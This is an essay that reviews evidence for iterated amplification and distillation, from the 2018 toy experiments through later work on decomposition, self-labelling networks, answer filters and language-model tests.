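The answers are λy.y and λw.w. With the actions recorded for these two terms, Affable could evaluate every later term by itself, including terms that compute powers of numbers and terms whose evaluation never ends.

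Two small examples can cover so much because the procedure involves only a few kinds of situation, which larger terms repeat more often. Elkins followed the CEK machine, a standard scheme that evaluates a term in small steps. At each step it tracks the current expression, the values of the variables, and what remains to be done. An expression is a variable, a function, or one expression applied to another. The second example presumably adds the case where the machine must look past the most recent variable, y, to find the value of x.

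The number k in this language is a function that applies another function k times, just as σ^k in the permutation task applies σ k times. In 2018, H' needed thousands of oracle calls to imitate the permutation rule and could still make mistakes. Affable repeats recorded actions exactly, and Elkins confirmed that the actions were correct by reading them as program code. But Affable has to carry out every step each time it evaluates a term. Ought planned to add distillation later, so the experiment shows that a few demonstrations can specify a rule for unlimited questions, but not that a network can learn the answers.

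### Networks that keep splitting questions

In *Recursion of Thought*, Lee and Kim (2023) trained networks to split problems into subproblems, and the networks continued to do this after training. To add 408 and 351, the model solves 8 + 1 and then 40 + 35, which it splits again into 0 + 5 and 4 + 3. It works on each subproblem in a fresh context and returns the answer to the context where the subproblem arose. The transformers could read only 2,048 symbols at a time, but splitting let them solve problems whose full working was far longer.

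Lee and Kim tested eight tasks, four in arithmetic and four standard algorithmic problems such as finding the longest common subsequence of two strings. A transformer with only 536,000 parameters reached near-perfect accuracy on problems as large as 64-digit addition and 32-digit multiplication. When they trained the same kind of network to answer without intermediate steps, its accuracy fell fastest as the problems grew.

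These networks failed even with correct labels, so an X of the same size would probably fail too. Keeping the recursion avoids the limits of a single pass.

It also makes accuracy on small steps critical. A large problem can contain hundreds or thousands of subproblems, and Lee and Kim estimate that each needs accuracy above 99.9%. If 1,000 subproblems all have to be right and errors are independent, 99.9% accuracy on each gives a correct final answer only 37% of the time. Getting 95% of final answers right would take 99.995% accuracy on each subproblem. Lee and Kim also tried prompting GPT-3 to split problems without training it for the task, but could not reach satisfactory accuracy.

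Their training data contained the correct steps and answers for problems of every size they tested, so no network had to learn from its own answers. The learned procedure did not carry over to larger problems. A network trained on 8-digit multiplication could not multiply 16-digit numbers, although the written method is the same. A network that imitates a splitting rule on examples of one size therefore may not have learned the general rule, which Affable's recorded actions did capture. The 2018 experiments did not test H' on problems larger than those it was trained on.

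### Labelling slightly harder problems

A network can also produce its own training targets without a rule for splitting problems, if it can already solve problems slightly harder than those it trained on. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) used this ability in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They first trained a small transformer on correctly labelled easy problems. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 new problems, usually one step harder, and then trained on its own answers and the earlier data.

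The network started with labelled addition problems of up to 16 digits, with the digits written in reverse order. Each round made the problems one digit longer, and the network eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. When copying or reversing strings, it went from 10 symbols to over 120. It achieved both results without a filter to remove wrong answers.

These tasks suit the method because the answer format breaks them into small steps. In reversed addition, the network writes the last digit first, so each digit depends only on two digits of the input and a carry. The researchers supplied no rule for turning a 17-digit sum into 16-digit sums, but they chose a format in which a longer sum mostly repeats the same step.

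Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that a loop of this kind can work. Their network receives a starting state y_0 and a list of L permutations, and has to write down every state in turn:

y_1 = g_1(y_0), y_2 = g_2(y_1), ..., y_L = g_L(y_(L−1)).

At each step, the model has to find the right permutation in the list and apply it to the current state. A longer list makes the right permutation harder to find, because attention spreads over more entries, but doesn't make it harder to apply.

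Training on short lists does not fully teach the network to focus on the correct entry. Of the 120 permutations of five elements, 24 send a given element to a given place, so a network that uses the wrong permutation still has a one-in-five chance of getting the right next state. Training therefore pushes it less strongly towards a sharp focus. The network learns to focus well enough to handle lists twice as long as those in training, but not much longer ones.

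Huang and colleagues proved that the loop can continue. A network trained on length 2^k can solve length 2^(k+1) almost perfectly, so its answers at that length are good training targets. Training on them sharpens its attention enough for the next doubling. The argument resembles the induction on recursion depth in iterated amplification, except that the network gets correct answers at the next level by extrapolating instead of by using a splitting rule.

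The proof covers a simplified network with one layer, in the limit of a very large vocabulary. The network first learns from correct examples to apply single permutations. That part is then frozen, and further training adjusts only two blocks of the attention weights. But an experiment with a less restricted one-layer network gave the predicted result. Huang and colleagues supplied correct labels only at length 5, then had the network label lists of length 10, 20 and 40 itself. The final network was almost perfect up to length 160.

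Self-labelling was not always necessary. When the permutations were rotations of a cycle of six elements, training on length 5 alone was enough to reach length 160. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that only one rotation takes a given element to another. In their theory, the number of rotations grows without limit, so a wrong entry rarely gives the right answer and the network learns to focus more sharply. But with only six rotations, a wrong entry still gives the right answer one time in six, almost as often as with the other permutations, so these coincidences alone may not explain why the two cases differed in the experiment.

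A recurrent network in *PAR* (2026) learned to track states without labels for the intermediate steps and kept 85% accuracy at 16 times its training length. It still needed correct final answers, which iterated amplification does without.

### Filtering out wrong labels

The loop that had worked for reversed addition failed on ordinary addition, where the answer starts with the most significant digit. Lee and colleagues started from labelled sums of up to 10 digits, and accuracy collapsed within ten rounds. In ordinary addition, the first digit can depend on a carry from the far end of the sum, so each step may need much more of the input.

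They noticed that wrong answers to problems beyond the training range were often too short, so they removed answers noticeably shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds. The filter doesn't use the correct answers, but it assumes that sums of equal-length numbers should have about the same number of digits.

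Multiplication needed a stronger filter. The labelled examples used numbers of up to five digits and included the intermediate products and sums. After seven rounds without filtering, the network multiplied two six-digit numbers correctly only 13.7% of the time. The researchers then trained five networks from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the networks averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the kept answers were correct.

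The vote improves the labels by rejecting many problems. If each network were right 31% of the time and their errors were independent, at least four would be right on only about 3.5% of problems. The networks probably agreed on more problems than that because some problems are easier than others, but the retained set would then contain more of the easy ones. Combining the vote with the length filter produced near-perfect accuracy on products of two nine-digit numbers after 31 rounds. A faster schedule reached ten digits in 19 rounds.

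This vote helps because separately trained networks, unlike copies of a single network, can make different mistakes. It fails when most of the networks make the same mistake.

Lee and colleagues also compared voting with an outside check. They trained networks to find the shortest path through a maze without loops, starting from labelled paths of up to nine steps. Training on the networks' unfiltered answers collapsed, but keeping only answers that three networks agreed on extended the range to about 30 steps. Filtering with a program that checked every move and the final position worked about as well. Such a check can confirm the answer because a maze without loops has only one path between two points that never repeats a point. It would not have been enough for the 2018 graphs, where several routes could connect the same two vertices.

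The researchers added errors to the data for reversed addition to measure how many wrong labels training could tolerate. Performance stayed steady up to a certain error rate and then fell sharply, and the network tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five. Dropped or slightly altered digits near the end of an answer did more damage than random numbers of the right length. This fits the argument that random errors largely cancel out, while the network can learn errors that follow a pattern.

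The networks also memorised some of their mistakes. Lee and colleagues rechecked problems that an earlier network had labelled wrongly and found that accuracy on them fell over further rounds. Their loop keeps old answers in the training data, whereas the 2018 system soon discarded them. But memorised mistakes did not necessarily stop the network from solving harder problems, as long as they remained a small share of the data.

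Researchers now use filters of this kind with general language models. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) has a model answer questions without known answers, prompts the same model to check its answers, and trains it on the answers that pass. One version of *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026) treats the most common answer among a model's attempts at a mathematics problem as correct. These attempts all come from one model, so they are more likely to share a systematic mistake than answers from separately trained networks.

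*GATES* (2026) is closer to amplification. It gives one copy of a model a document with relevant evidence, discards the copy's minority answers, and trains the model to reach the remaining answers without the document. Like X learning from Amplify(X), the model learns from a version of itself with extra help. But that help is a document rather than answers to subquestions, and none of these three methods combines easier answers into a hard one.

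### Easier problems and an outside check

In *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), a language model receives a difficult integral and writes easier variants of it, then easier variants of those. It practises on the variants by reinforcement learning, and a program checks each answer by numerical integration. Simonds and Yoshiyama call this recursive problem decomposition, but it is not decomposition in the sense used here, because the model never combines the answers to the variants into an answer to the original.

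One of the paper's own examples shows the difference:

1. The original problem is ∫ (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) dx.
2. The first variant is ∫ x²/(x⁴ + 1) dx.
3. The second variant is ∫ 1/(x² + 1) dx.
4. The third variant is ∫ 1/x² dx.

Solving the last integral gives −1/x, which does not directly help solve the original. The steps also do not get steadily easier. The original simplifies to the second variant, because x⁴ + 2x² + 1 = (x² + 1)², and its answer is arctan x. The first variant is considerably harder than both. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants were harder than intended, and about 8% in one experiment were effectively unsolvable. The unsolvable variants did little harm to training because the model earned no reward for them.

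After training on ten integrals and about 500 variants of each, a model with three billion parameters improved from 1% to 82% accuracy on 100 test problems. When it trained on the ten original integrals alone, its accuracy never rose above 3% and soon fell to zero. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing about how to solve a problem when every attempt fails.

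Simonds and Yoshiyama conclude that the gradual increase in difficulty was essential. But the comparison changed the number of problems, from ten to about 5,000, as well as their difficulty. A run on thousands of integrals as hard as the original ten would have separated the two effects.

They also trained a larger model on variants of past qualifying exams for the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition. Its score on the 2025 exam rose from 50% to 73%. Further practice on variants of the questions it still got wrong brought the score to 90%. However, a question then counted as solved if any attempt during this practice passed the numerical check, so the 90% is not comparable with the score of a model that has to give a single answer.

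The check works as well on a hard integral as on an easy one, because testing a proposed answer takes much less skill than finding it. The model can therefore learn from reward without relying on its earlier answers being correct. This training method resembles AlphaZero more than it resembles iterated amplification. The check still had loopholes, and the researchers had to add filters because early models sometimes gave the integral sign itself as the answer.

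### Which experiments support the 2018 result

| Experiment | Source of the decomposition | Check on answers during training | Decomposition discarded after training? | Range beyond the labelled problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Hand-written rule, imitated by H' | None for full questions, though look-ups of single facts are always correct | Yes | From single facts to exponents of up to 63 |
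| Ought | A person's actions on two terms | None, but Elkins read the recorded rule as code | No | All later terms |
| Lee and Kim | Correct worked steps | Correct labels at every size | No | None from 8-digit to 16-digit multiplication |
| Lee and colleagues, reversed addition | None beyond the order of the digits | None | Not applicable | From 16 to 100 digits |
| Lee and colleagues, multiplication | Worked steps in the labelled examples | Agreement between networks, and answer length | No | From 5 to 10 digits per number |
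| Huang and colleagues | Worked steps in the labelled examples | None | No | From length 5 to 160 |
| Simonds and Yoshiyama | None, only easier variants written by a model | Numerical integration | Not applicable | From 1% to 82% on test integrals |

The self-labelling experiments give the best independent support for one part of the 2018 result, which is that a network can learn from its own earlier answers over many rounds without drifting from the correct ones. Lee and colleagues observed this on several tasks, and Huang and colleagues proved it for a simplified network on a different task. Failures in these experiments also show that the loop is not stable by default and can collapse when too many labels are wrong.

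But these networks could take the next step only because they already generalised a little beyond their training data. Iterated amplification depends less on this. If X can compute σ^6 but guesses at random on σ^13, H can still use X's answers to find σ^13. For multiplication without intermediate steps, Lee and colleagues report that networks generalised too poorly for self-labelling to work. A splitting rule could still supply correct targets there, although a small X might be unable to learn them in one pass.

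Ought's evaluator and Lee and Kim's networks support the claim that a suitable splitting rule can reduce hard questions to easy ones, but neither used a learner's imperfect answers to produce training targets. LADDER succeeds mainly because it can check answers reliably, so it offers little evidence about training without such a check.

The closest match is a 2023 experiment by Zhang and Parkes, which Lee and colleagues describe as related to their own. In each round, a model solved addition problems step by step and then trained to give the same answers without the steps. Over these rounds, it progressed from 6-digit to 24-digit sums. As in the 2018 experiments, slower reasoning produced the answers that the model learned to give faster, but the model wrote out the steps itself instead of sending subquestions to other copies. This supports repeated distillation on a task outside the original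 five, though addition is one of the easiest tasks to extend to larger sizes.

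## What the results say about natural-language tasks

All five tasks in the 2018 experiments have exact algorithms, but iterated amplification is meant for questions without them, which people mostly ask and answer in ordinary language. Christiano and colleagues warn that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a network could learn the messy decompositions that people would produce.

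The paper lists three more simplifications. The experiments used problems whose answers a program can compute, so they needed few resources and were easy to score. X learned by copying answers rather than by maximising a learned reward. The training questions covered every subquestion that H might ask. The list omits the primitive questions, although every target ultimately depended on these look-ups, which always returned the truth.

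### Comparing two transit systems

Christiano and colleagues give choosing between two designs for a public transit system as an example of a realistic task. A model could imitate human judgments, but those may be far from optimal. It could learn from how transit systems turn out, but each new data point takes ten years. With amplification, the overseer asks copies of X which design is more useful, which costs less overall, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits further into questions about construction, maintenance, non-financial downsides such as the effect on the landscape, and how to weigh present costs against future ones. To estimate construction costs, a copy of X might look for comparable projects and work out how this one differs.

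When H halves an exponent, correct subanswers guarantee a correct answer, but they don't when H splits the transit question into cost and usefulness. Even with correct figures for both, someone still has to decide how much money a shorter journey is worth. Separate answers can also miss connections between the parts. For instance, a design may be cheap to build because it closes a busy line for three years, during which some passengers may buy cars and never come back. Neither adding up construction costs nor forecasting ridership requires a copy to check for this link.

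Splitting a question doesn't always make it simpler. A cost estimate for a planned tunnel may be based on the cost of a similar tunnel elsewhere. If that tunnel has been built, there is a record of its cost. If it is also only planned, its estimate may be based on the first one, and the two estimates can support each other whether or not they are right, like two variables defined in terms of each other.

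Some branches end in facts, such as the interest rate on the city's debt, though even current ridership needs correcting for measurement problems. Other branches end in forecasts, such as how common delays will be, or in preferences, such as how much the city cares about distant costs. No record contains that preference, and residents will disagree about it. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such value judgments from the way the overseer combines answers. The 2018 tasks required no value judgments, so they did not test this.

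X's answers in the 2018 experiments were also either right or wrong. Two good reports comparing the same transit designs might each run to several pages and not share a sentence, so training X to reproduce the overseer's text would partly reward it for matching the wording. Random mistakes would also be harder to filter out. They largely cancel in the permutation task because all the correct targets agree, but good reports can differ from one another as much as bad ones do.

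Ought gave a related reason in 2019 for changing its experiments. A demonstration shows an agent what to do, but if the agent can't copy it exactly, the demonstration doesn't show which departures are worse. Ought therefore switched from having people break down tasks to having them break down the evaluation of finished answers. Judging which of two answers is better yields a reward for training, and Christiano and colleagues also expected many applications to use rewards.

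Someone choosing the training questions would start with comparisons of transit designs, then have to add questions about interest rates, delays, landscapes and whatever else an overseer might ask. The mixture also determines how much of the network's capacity goes to each subject. This is easier today than it was in 2018, because a language model already trained on a large body of text can give a reasonable answer to most of these questions from the start.

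Finally, the transit task has no withheld labels against which to measure X's true accuracy. If an overseer always forgot maintenance costs, X would learn to omit them too and would still match its targets well. The first evidence of the mistake might come from the city's budget ten years later.

### A gain in every round

Christiano and colleagues expect amplification to work on natural-language tasks even if the decompositions are clumsy. The copies of X don't need to collaborate efficiently, because the subanswers only have to help "at all". If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no careers or office politics to distract them. Human organisations often do much better than individuals even without these advantages.

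In the transit example, one last copy of X would read the subanswers and compare the designs. Christiano and colleagues say this copy will do better than one that hadn't seen the subanswers. This isn't certain, because bad subanswers can mislead it. Suppose X alone picks the better design 70% of the time. If the subanswers correct a fifth of its mistakes but mislead it in a tenth of the cases it would have got right, its accuracy gains 6 percentage points and loses 7, for a net drop to 69%. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) raises a similar objection to methods in which a language model writes its own subproblems, since nothing guarantees that these are easier or helpful.

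There is often room for improvement, though. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 measurement by Press and colleagues. Of the questions for which a language model could answer every subquestion correctly, it still got about 40% wrong. An overseer could answer many of these correctly just by combining the correct subanswers.

A single improvement is not enough, because the method has to repeat it. Suppose, as an illustration, that one number measures the quality of X's answers. Amplification raises it by a share g, and distillation then loses a share l. One round multiplies the quality by

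(1 + g)(1 − l),

so X improves only if l is smaller than g/(1 + g). If g is 10%, distillation must lose less than 9.1%. With a loss of 5%, X improves by 4.5% per round and doubles its quality in 16 rounds. With a loss of 9%, doubling takes almost 700 rounds, and with a loss of 10%, X gets worse.

The gain also must not shrink too quickly from round to round. If it starts at 10% and halves every round, X never becomes more than about 21% better, even if distillation loses nothing. This could easily happen with transit designs. Once X has learned to consider cost, usefulness and risk in one pass, asking about them separately may add little, and the overseer would need to find better questions.

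The 2018 tasks avoided this problem because a single split, with correct subanswers, turned a blind guess into a correct answer. The experiments therefore show that the loop can work with gains that large, but they don't test whether it works with gains of 10%.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports smaller gains. A model trained on its own solutions to problems in a small string-transformation language, with an interpreter checking every solution exactly. Its performance rose from round to round, but the gains did not accelerate. When the original and trained models were each allowed many attempts per problem, the original overtook the trained one. Training had made the model more likely to find solutions it could already find. This experiment did not involve splitting, which is supposed to let X find solutions it otherwise couldn't, but it shows that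 steady gains alone are not evidence of new abilities.

### What it takes to learn a splitting rule

Christiano and colleagues also expect that learning to split questions will remain much easier than learning to answer them. But the low number of oracle calls in the 2018 experiments doesn't include the work of finding a good rule for splitting questions to demonstrate. That work is quick for permutation powers, but shortest paths already required a fairly elaborate procedure.

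In natural-language tasks, most of the effort may go into finding a rule for breaking a question into smaller ones. A fluent reader can tell at once that two sentences contradict each other but would struggle to name the smaller questions that settle it. Evans and colleagues thought that people's usual ways of solving problems were unlikely to provide the most useful decompositions. Researchers would have to find out which kinds help most and then train experts to produce them.

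Ought ran into this difficulty in its 2019 experiments. A judge had to decide which of two answers about a music review was honest, but could read at most 650 characters, too few to cover the review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a different judge then had to settle each disputed reply in the same way. Ought had hoped that good questioning strategies would emerge as people played, but none did, and both the participants and Ought's staff found it hard to devise any. Ought concluded that it had not yet shown that the approach worked reliably.

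The trees of questions also became very large. One still had no answer after more than two months, 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people. Size alone would not rule out amplification, which needs only one split per training target because X answers the subquestions. But if the trees never finish, researchers can't tell whether a strategy leads to the right answer.

Reppert and colleagues, who also worked at Ought, had more success when they divided the work differently, writing programs that split questions about scientific papers into several calls to a language model. For example, to find out which placebo a medical trial used, a program first located the relevant passage and then queried the model about it. On new papers, accuracy rose from 25% with simpler programs to 65% on this task, from 53% to 70% on whether participants had followed the treatment, and from 38%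 to 69% on questions about language-processing research.

So people can decompose some real language tasks usefully. But Reppert and colleagues developed their programs by comparing the output with correct answers, finding the step that had failed and improving it. An overseer in iterated amplification would have no correct answers to compare with. Most of the questions were also about what a paper contained, and answering them is closer to looking something up than to choosing between transit systems. The researchers also did not train the model on the improved answers.

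The number of demonstrations a model needs depends on how regular the decompositions are. Ought trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on human decompositions of estimation questions. For example, to estimate the number of cells in a tiny frog, the model should break the question into finding the frog's volume, finding the volume of one cell, and dividing. Even in a rigid format, GPT-2's steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time. Some of the other steps may also have been valid, since dividing the frog's weight by the weight of a cell would work too.

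### The projects proposed in 2019

Evans and colleagues designed their projects partly to bring amplification closer to natural-language tasks. They wrote that no published research on amplification had yet aimed at such tasks, and that a method for aligning advanced systems would probably have to handle them. They wanted a single model to learn many kinds of decomposition, whereas the 2018 experiments had trained a new model for each problem.

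Their first project used school mathematics, with questions such as this one:

g(y) = y − 2, f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³. What is the derivative of f at x = 1?

The overseer could first ask for f as a polynomial (3x³ + x² − 2x), then for its derivative (9x² + 2x − 2), and then for the derivative's value at 1 (9). Each subquestion differs in kind, whereas the 2018 rules mostly produced smaller versions of the same question. A program generates the problems from simpler parts, so running it backwards could supply a first set of decompositions. Human experts could add their own later.

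The second project used execution traces, the step-by-step records that Reed and de Freitas had used to train networks. A model would learn how programs split up their work and then try to produce the programs' results in one call. Evans and colleagues expected this to be difficult because the distilled model's errors would affect its later training. They suggested programs that work with databases or text, so that the same framework could eventually learn from human decompositions in natural language.

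In the third project, the model would answer easy questions in one call and split those on which its confidence is low. This requires a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. Splitting questions this way addresses a problem with the 2018 design, in which X has to answer every subquestion in one pass, including those that one pass cannot handle.

The summary post *Machine Learning Projects on IDA* said in 2019 that its authors were not working on the projects and were looking for collaborators. There seems to be no published report of anyone carrying out the projects as described, though some later experiments cover parts of them. For instance, Lee and Kim's networks learned to split arithmetic problems, but they learned from correct answers to problems of every size.

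### Early tests with language models

Ought's machine-learning work in 2019 included a system that answered questions from the Complex Web Questions dataset, such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. GPT-2 split each question into subquestions, and the system looked them up on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

In the terms of the 2018 experiments, GPT-2 corresponded to H', and Google to both X and the primitive questions. The system never learned to answer a full question by itself. Ought gave no score for searching for the whole question, so the 30% doesn't show how much splitting it helped. Ought described its results as "initial (weak) evidence" that training language models to decompose might be promising.

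EleutherAI, an open research collective, made such a comparison with GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers gave it nested arithmetic problems such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. In one condition, the ten examples in the prompt showed every intermediate step, and in another they showed only the answers. Writing out steps also gives a model more computation, so in a further condition the researchers padded the answer-only version with blanks to match the length of the step-by-step version.

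| Nesting depth | Correct with steps | Correct without steps | Correct without steps, padded | Responses with missing or unreadable steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 13.9% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 46.3% |

The steps greatly improved accuracy at every depth. Padding did not help, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Accuracy still fell quickly with depth because individual steps went wrong more often and GPT-3 lost track of the brackets.

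EleutherAI's second test comes closer to an amplified system. Each function was defined by several calls to a simpler one, and GPT-3 worked out which calls it needed, evaluated them separately and combined the results. It solved 22.0%, 5.7% and 0.9% of problems at depths 1, 2 and 3, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0% when it answered directly.

These scores may understate what splitting can do, because the printed examples for GPT-3 contain mistakes. One prompt defines g(x) as 2f(x + 1) + 5f(x − 3), so g(5) depends on f(6) and f(2), but the subquestions in the worked example are about f(3) and f(7). Another gives f(5) as 5 but then uses 44 in the calculation. If GPT-3 saw the examples in this form, it was learning from an overseer's incorrect demonstrations.

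The third test used MathQA, a set of math word problems with five answer choices each. GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, with or without worked solutions to imitate, compared with 20% for guessing. EleutherAI attributes this to the problems having no single procedure and the worked solutions leaving out the difficult steps. For example, a solution may use the rule that distance equals speed times time without stating it. Splitting problems helped GPT-3 when the researchers had already reduced them to a fixed procedure, but not when GPT-3 had to work out the procedure from a word problem.

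This was a limitation of GPT-3 and should not count against newer models, which are far better at mathematics. For instance, Simonds and Yoshiyama solved most of a university integration exam with a model that had only about one twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters. No one seems to have published a rerun of EleutherAI's three tests on a current model. High scores would show that models can now find the procedure in a word problem, but not that amplification could have taught them to. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* that most reinforcement learning for language models requires correct answers or a program that can check them.

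### Training on assembled answers without an answer key

In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that the models had put together, which neither Ought nor EleutherAI did. The models split a problem, answered the parts, trained on the combined answer and repeated this with harder problems. The researchers supplied the splits, and the training used no correct answers to the full problems.

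The experiments began with small transformers that had been trained on correct answers to easy problems in three algorithmic tasks. One model had to find routes through a chain of rooms. When trained on answers assembled from shorter routes, it progressed from one room to 13. Training it instead on its own direct answers to the longer problems brought little or no improvement.

Final accuracy depended heavily on the model's initial accuracy on single rooms. A model that started at 99.4% on single rooms averaged 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms after training, while one that started at 79.9% averaged only 19.4%. If mistakes in different rooms were independent, answering each room separately and joining the answers would give averages of about 96% and 25%. Both trained models were less accurate than that, so answering in one pass seems to have lost some of the accuracy that splitting could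 provide.

Shin and colleagues also tested a faulty rule for addition, which adds blocks of digits separately and writes the results side by side. It works for 1133 + 2244, where 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 give 3377. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks add to 33 and 105, so the rule gives 33105 instead of 3405. Training on these answers improved the model at first and then made it worse. Discarding every problem with a carry between blocks restored the progress. The model could still solve such problems, perhaps because it had learned to carry within blocks.

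Discarding bad answers sometimes left too little to learn from. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of one symbol in a string. The rule compared the longest runs in the two halves, so it missed any longer run that crossed the middle. With these cases removed, the model saw no examples of such runs, and its accuracy was close to zero when the crossing run was three symbols longer than any run in either half. A transit overseer who always judges cost and usefulness separately could cause the same problem. Even if every target were correct, X might see no examples in which the two interact.

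The team then tested language tasks. In one, a model read instructions such as "output the first five lines, then sort them in descending order" and wrote a chain of computer commands. In another, it answered questions such as "When did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" by first identifying that person as King George III. Answers assembled from such steps were more accurate than the model's direct answers, and training on them improved performance even on problems with more steps than the training examples. The gains were smaller for commands that never appeared in the assembled examples, although the model had learned each of them individually.

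This is the closest any of these experiments has come to amplification on language without correct answers to the full questions. It confirms that the basic loop is not limited to permutations and graphs. The loop often couldn't fully succeed by itself, but Shin and colleagues found that even imperfect assembled answers could give a model a useful start for reinforcement learning. The language tasks also keep much of what made the 2018 tasks easy, since the instructions come already divided into steps and each question has a short factual answer. No model had to learn from people how to split an open-ended question.

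Other methods from 2025 and 2026 also need no labels, but they don't build answers from subanswers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes rewarding a model when its answer matches the one it gives most often. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), the model also makes up the problems, and the paper warns that without outside grounding the model can reinforce its own errors. Rentschler and Roberts reward a model according to how an evaluator answers questions about its output, such as whether the reasoning is consistent. They report accuracy comparable to that of training on labels, and gains on open-ended tasks. Their method is a little like Ought's approach of breaking down the evaluation, but the questions don't split the task itself.

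Deep Cogito claims in *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) that it trains general language models by iterated distillation and amplification, and that the method works in all domains, not only those with checkable answers. According to a footnote, the amplification step resembles letting the model reason at length, verify answers or try several times. Deep Cogito describes no overseer who splits questions, so this is not iterated amplification in the sense of the 2018 paper. It is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search.

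Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) reports that its largest model reasons in 60% fewer steps than a comparable model from DeepSeek. It attributes this to training that turned some of the reasoning into intuition. The company gives benchmark scores but no comparison that isolates the effect of repeating the loop. Training also used human-written data, so the results don't show what the loop could achieve without such data.

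### How much a success on toy tasks should count

The 2018 experiments were a sensible first check. A network that learns from its own answers could easily have ended up producing nonsense, as several self-labelling networks did in later experiments. If this had happened even with exact splits and perfect look-ups, there would have been little reason to try the method on transit systems. With a human overseer, the researchers might not have been able to tell whether a failure came from the person, the imitator or the training loop.

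One can also object that the experiments did not test what Evans and colleagues call a "strong assumption", that people can split every hard task into slightly easier ones. The 2018 researchers chose tasks they already knew how to split, so on this view the experiments could be expected to succeed whether or not amplification can ever work on language.

Both views are compatible with a modest update. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone gives amplification a 50% chance of working on natural-language tasks. They expect the toy experiments to succeed 95% of the time if it can work and 70% of the time if it cannot, because people might be unable to split real questions even though the training loop is sound. A success then raises their confidence from 50% to 58%. A failure would have lowered it to 14%, so the experiments were worth running mainly because they could have failed.

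It is uncertain how far even the training loop's stability carries over to natural-language tasks, because it depended on true look-ups and on very large gains from each split. With pretrained models, X no longer has to start from random answers, which removes one of the earlier worries. Pretrained models also make a direct test possible. People would split open-ended questions, a model would learn from the assembled answers over several rounds, and independent experts would judge whether its one-pass answers improved each round.
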